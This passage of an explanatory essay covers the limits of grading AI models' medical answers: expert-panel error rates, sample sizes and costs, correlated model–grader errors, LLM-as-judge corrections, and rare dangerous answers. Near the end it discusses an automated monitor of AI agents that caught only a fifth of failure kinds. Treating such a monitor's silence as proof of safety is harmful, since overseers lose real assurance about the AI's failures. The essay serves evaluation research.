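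A patient could not have noticed some of the errors. GPT-4 gave high ratings to well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease works or whether it runs in families. The specialists had rated one answer about inherited risk completely accurate, but when GPT-4o graded it 50 times, it gave 5 out of 5 in 52% of runs and 1 out of 5 in 34%.

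## When a subject can no longer be graded

Experts can make up for random mistakes in their grading by grading more answers, because the better of two models will eventually score higher. But this takes more of their time, so mistakes and disagreements can turn an adequate supply of experts into a shortage. A worked example that combines accuracy, hours and price can show which of the three makes grading impossible first.

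### A panel that is right four times in five

Suppose three experts mark each answer right or wrong by majority vote, and their verdict is correct on a share q of answers. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the panel is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, the formula for the emergency patients' blind graders gives an expected score of:

score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.8, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 0.76 + 0.01 = 77%, and a perfect model scores only 80%. The five-point difference between the first two shrinks to three because random errors multiply every difference by 2q − 1, which is 0.6 here.

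The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two models' expected scores. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A perfect panel would need to grade about 430 answers per model to tell the two models apart, and the panel that is right 80% of the time would need about 3,200. The smaller difference between the expected scores accounts for a little over half of the increase, in proportional terms. The rest is because scores near 75% vary more by chance than scores near 95%.

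If each expert spends 15 minutes on an answer, the panel spends 45 minutes in total. At $150 an hour, the perfect panel then needs about 320 hours and $48,000 per model, while the imperfect one needs 2,400 hours and $360,000. A large AI developer could afford either, but a field whose experts can spare 500 hours per model could grade the answers only with the perfect panel.

The same 500 hours would be enough for this test if the panel were right about 97% of the time. Raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% would cut the work to 990 hours, which helps more than doubling the number of experts. The experts' errors are therefore the binding limit and the first problem to fix, although someone running the test would run out of hours and probably complain of a shortage of experts.

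The 80% is a guess. Measuring a panel's accuracy requires something more reliable than the panel, and agreement among its members gives only an indirect estimate. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows how to correct a medical test's measured accuracy for unreliable expert readings, but the correction requires the experts' kappa, a measure of how much they agree beyond chance, so several experts have to read the same cases.

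When experts disagree about the right answer, grading against their majority view can hide a difference between human experts and AI models. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with several AI models on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the reference standard. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. When all five agreed, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. When the five split three to two, the three radiologists' score fell to 0.72 and the models scored about 0.76.

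On the disputed images alone, the models appeared slightly better than radiologists. Some of those images may have been equally hard for both, but a three-to-two majority can't show this. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low agreement. This would reveal a weak model, but only on the cases that experts find clear.

### What happens as models improve

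In each row of the next table, the better model makes half as many errors as the other. The hours are per model, at 45 minutes per answer.

| True accuracy of the two models | Answers, perfect panel | Hours | Answers, panel right 80% of the time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 60 | 250 | 190 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 150 | 890 | 670 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 320 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
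| 95% and 97.5% | 900 | 680 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 1,700 | 72,000 | 54,000 |

Even a perfect panel takes longer to tell better models apart, because they make fewer errors to compare. The imperfect panel needs about three times as many hours as the perfect one in the first row and 31 times as many in the last. The ratio rises with every row because a wrong mark matters more when real errors are rare.

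The hours available determine whether a shortage of experts or the experts' own errors stop the grading first. With 500 hours per model, a perfect panel can separate the models in the first three rows of the table, but the imperfect panel fails in the second row, where the models are only 80% and 90% accurate. The experts' errors therefore stop the grading two halvings of the models' error rate earlier than a shortage of hours alone would. In a field with only 50 hours to spare, even a perfect panel couldn't complete the first row, so the shortage would stop the grading first.

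Comparing more models and asking narrower questions also bring the limit closer. Ten models produce five times as many answers to grade as two, so experts have less time for each model. When questions are narrower, fewer experts can grade each one. If 500 hours of cardiologists' time has to cover five subspecialties, and only members of a subspecialty can grade its questions, each subspecialty has about 100 hours.

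A test designer can move up the table by asking harder questions, on which the same two models might score 60% and 80%. But experts are also more likely to be wrong about hard questions, as the answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam suggest, and fewer of them will be qualified to grade the answers. If the panel's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, telling the two models apart takes about 2,400 answers instead of 250, so the harder test would not reduce the amount of grading.

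### Getting more from the same hours

Anyone who knows the panel's accuracy can work backwards from a model's score to its true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for automated graders. In the worked example, a score of 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90%. The correction removes the bias, but telling two models apart still takes just as many graded answers, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance variation as much as the difference between the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when a grader is only slightly better than guessing.

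The grader's accuracy is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automated grader's scores differed by 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. Correcting for the grader's errors reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a plausible range from −14.6 to 19.7, so the paper concluded that the result couldn't support a headline claim.

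Medical researchers have used such corrections for decades because many reference standards are imperfect. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. Compared with biopsies, the cell test had a sensitivity of 0.65, meaning that it detected 65% of the cases the biopsies had found. But the biopsies themselves had a sensitivity of only 0.74. One method of correcting for their errors raised the estimate of the cell test's sensitivity to 0.89, and another lowered it to 0.50.

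In simulations, the method that gave 0.89 was more accurate, provided that the two tests erred independently and the biopsy's error rates were known. It could produce impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 1, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. The same arithmetic would apply to checking an automated grader against fallible physicians. The correction may therefore fail when more than 90% of a model's answers are correct, which is also when it is needed.

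The panel could save time by having one expert mark each answer instead of three. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that when enough marks can be collected, the best way to find the better of two models on yes-or-no questions is to mark many items once each. If a majority of three experts is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, each expert must be right about 71% of the time. Telling the 90% and 95% models apart with single marks would then take about 7,500 answers per model but only 1,900 hours, which saves a fifth of the panel's time.

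That saving disappears if questions are expensive to write. The proof also assumes that wrong marks don't favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt still advise having several people mark a small sample first, to reveal disagreements and unclear instructions.

Under their model, a much larger saving seems possible. When two models give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, marking it can't change the difference between their scores. If the 90% and 95% models make independent errors, they will disagree on only 14% of questions. The panel that is right 80% of the time could identify the better model with about 1,200 questions, and would only need to judge the roughly 170 on which the models disagree. That would take about 130 hours for both models, compared with 4,800 hours for marking every answer in the original design.

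A field with 500 expert hours per model would have more than enough time to grade only the questions on which two models give different answers. But this method works only when someone can easily see that two answers are the same, and two long treatment plans will nearly always differ in some way. It also shows only which model is better. Experts would never see the questions on which both models make the same dangerous mistake.

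Automated graders can save only a limited amount of expert marking when they have to find the right answer themselves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if such a grader is no more accurate at marking than the model is at answering, it can at best halve the number of expert marks needed for an unbiased estimate. The perfect panel's 320 hours could fall to 160 at best, however many answers the automated grader marked. The limit doesn't apply when marking is much easier than answering, which is why a good rubric or a confirmed diagnosis is so valuable.

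### When models and graders make the same mistakes

In medicine, the panel's errors will often be related to the models' errors, though the discussion so far has treated them as unrelated. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* points out that a model trained on experts' labels will learn the experts' systematic errors along with their knowledge. A panel of similar experts would then mark those errors as correct.

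Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the panel marks each answer by comparing it with its own. Let e be the model's error rate and r the share of its errors that fall on questions the panel also gets wrong. The model's score is then:

score = q + e(2r − 1)

The table gives the scores when the panel is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, r is the panel's error rate, 20%.

| Share of the model's errors that the panel also makes | Model that is right 90% of the time | Model that is right 95% of the time |
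|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 77% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

When the panel shares half of the models' errors, all models get the same score, and grading more answers cannot separate them. When it shares more than half, the worse model scores higher because it repeats more of the panel's mistakes and so agrees with the panel more often. A model that repeated all of them would score 100%. Grading more answers would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. In practice, a panel that reads a model's reasoning may notice its own mistake, which would reduce the effect.

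Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely when every model is right wherever the grader is right, as in the bottom row. With real models, they found a partial version of this. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, ranked the ten leading models very differently from the answer key. They warn that high agreement rates don't prevent this. In the worst case, a grader that grades 95% of each model's answers correctly could reverse the order of two models almost ten points apart.

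Shared errors can be just as misleading in medical testing. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects only half of the patients with a disease. A new test that detects 80% of patients will appear to detect 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors in the reference standard usually make a classifier look worse than it is, and strongly correlated errors make it look better.

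Using models from several companies as graders doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. As graders, models overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

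*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten automated graders. With the same correction as for several criteria in one answer, averaging the ten is worth about as much as averaging three and a half independent graders (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

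We can largely only guess how many of a current model's errors physicians share, and the number probably varies by subject. Medical researchers have a method that doesn't require knowing it. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) advise settling disagreements between a new test and the old standard with a "fair umpire", such as how the patient's illness develops or whether the patient responds to treatment. The umpire can be imperfect as long as it doesn't favour either test.

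An umpire of this kind could show that a model was right and a panel wrong, which the panel's own marks can't. But it can't reveal an error that the model and panel share, because they don't disagree about it. The method also lacks settled rules. For *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that helped to answer their question.

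### Four subjects with different limits

The next table applies the model to four kinds of question. In the first three rows, the aim is to tell an AI that is 90% accurate from one that is 95% accurate, assuming independent errors. The accuracies and times are guesses, chosen to show how the limits differ.

| Subject | Accuracy of the marks | Expert time per answer | Hours per model | What binds first |
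|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common illness with a confirmed diagnosis | 95% | 10 minutes, one expert | 130 | Money |
| Treatment choice without a known best answer | 60% | 15 minutes, one expert | 9,500 | Disagreement |
| Rare disease with few specialists | 90% | 45 minutes, three experts | 990 | Number of experts |
| Result known only to one laboratory | Unknown | A minute or less | Can't be calculated | No independent check |

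For the common illness, the test would cost about $20,000 per model, and general internists could easily supply the time. Even distinguishing a model that is 98% accurate from one that is 99% accurate would take them only about 1,900 hours. But that comparison would need about 11,500 answers per model, so finding enough patients with a confirmed diagnosis might be harder than finding graders.

Most conditions have no single error-free test, according to *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013). *The problem with the ‘truth’* gives the example of endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Doctors have traditionally confirmed it by surgery, sometimes with a laboratory examination of the tissue, but both methods have known limitations.

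The 60% for treatment choices reflects a profession split 60 to 40, with the majority's choice counted as correct. Telling the two models apart would take 38,000 answers per model and cost $1.4 million. If one certified internist in ten graded for five hours a week, they could finish in less than a day. But the result would show only which model's answers match the majority more often, so more grading time would help only after a trial had established which treatment works.

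Experts are scarcest for the rare disease. With the same assumptions about who is willing to grade, the holders of the 197 American certificates in medical biochemical genetics could supply about 100 hours a week. Grading two models would take them 20 weeks, or nearly a year if their panels were right only 80% of the time. Developers might have replaced both models by then. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade AI answers to business problems, says that adding newer models becomes harder over time as an organisation loses access to the original experts. A new panel would grade differently, so the old and new scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

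A gene test that confirms the diagnosis could move some rare diseases into the first row, but the specialists would still have to grade advice about treatment.

In the last case, suppose a laboratory has measured how 20 newly made enzymes behave when heated and hasn't published the results. Its staff can mark a model's predictions in seconds, so their time doesn't limit grading. But a model that is 90% accurate would get about 18 right and one that is 95% accurate about 19, and 20 questions are too few to detect that difference reliably. A faulty thermometer could also have made all 20 measurements wrong. Nobody outside the laboratory could tell, so there is no way to estimate q.

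When a question relies on a contributor's own experiments, as some in Humanity's Last Exam did, hiring more experts in the field wouldn't help with grading, because they don't know the results either. Another laboratory would have to repeat the measurements.

### Ranking models and catching dangerous errors

Experts may lose the ability to rank strong models while still recognising dangerous answers. Separating a 98% model from a 99% one could take the imperfect panel 54,000 hours per model, but any pharmacist would notice a tenfold overdose in either model's answer. Conversely, graders may correctly rank two models by average score but miss the one answer that overlooks a rare and fatal drug interaction.

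Even accurate graders struggle to catch rare errors without raising many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and an expert correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous answers and 90% of the safe ones. The expert flags nine dangerous answers and 99 safe ones, so only 8% of the flagged answers are dangerous. Elangovan and colleagues calculate the same figure for diagnosing a disease that affects 1% of patients. As models improve, dangerous answers become rarer and this percentage falls.

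A second review can help if the two experts' errors are independent. A second, equally accurate expert could review the 108 flagged answers in 27 hours, at 15 minutes each, and would again flag about eight dangerous answers and ten safe ones. But the first expert would already have spent 250 hours reading all 1,000 answers.

A review that finds no dangerous errors also can't rule out a low rate of them. In 500 hours, a panel that spends 45 minutes per answer can read about 670 answers. If it finds no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.45% (3 divided by 670, a standard 95% limit). If the panel catches only 80% of such errors, the limit rises to about 0.56%. At that rate, a service that answers a million health questions a day could give up to about 5,600 dangerous answers daily.

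*Catching One in Five* (2026) found a similar problem with an automated grader that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The grader detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure, and in one batch it reported no failures. The paper argues that a report of no failures puts no upper limit on the true failure rate unless people independently check some of the records.

The records checked have to include cases that the system considered safe. *Symptom checkers* examined reviews of studies on apps that tell people how urgently they need care. None of those studies had followed up everyone an app had rated low priority, or even a random sample of them, although dangerous mistakes would be most likely to turn up in that group. The paper suggests contacting people later, for example by phone, and having a panel of clinicians decide in hindsight what each person should have done. Staff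 without medical training could make many of the calls, so clinicians would mainly review people who had got worse.
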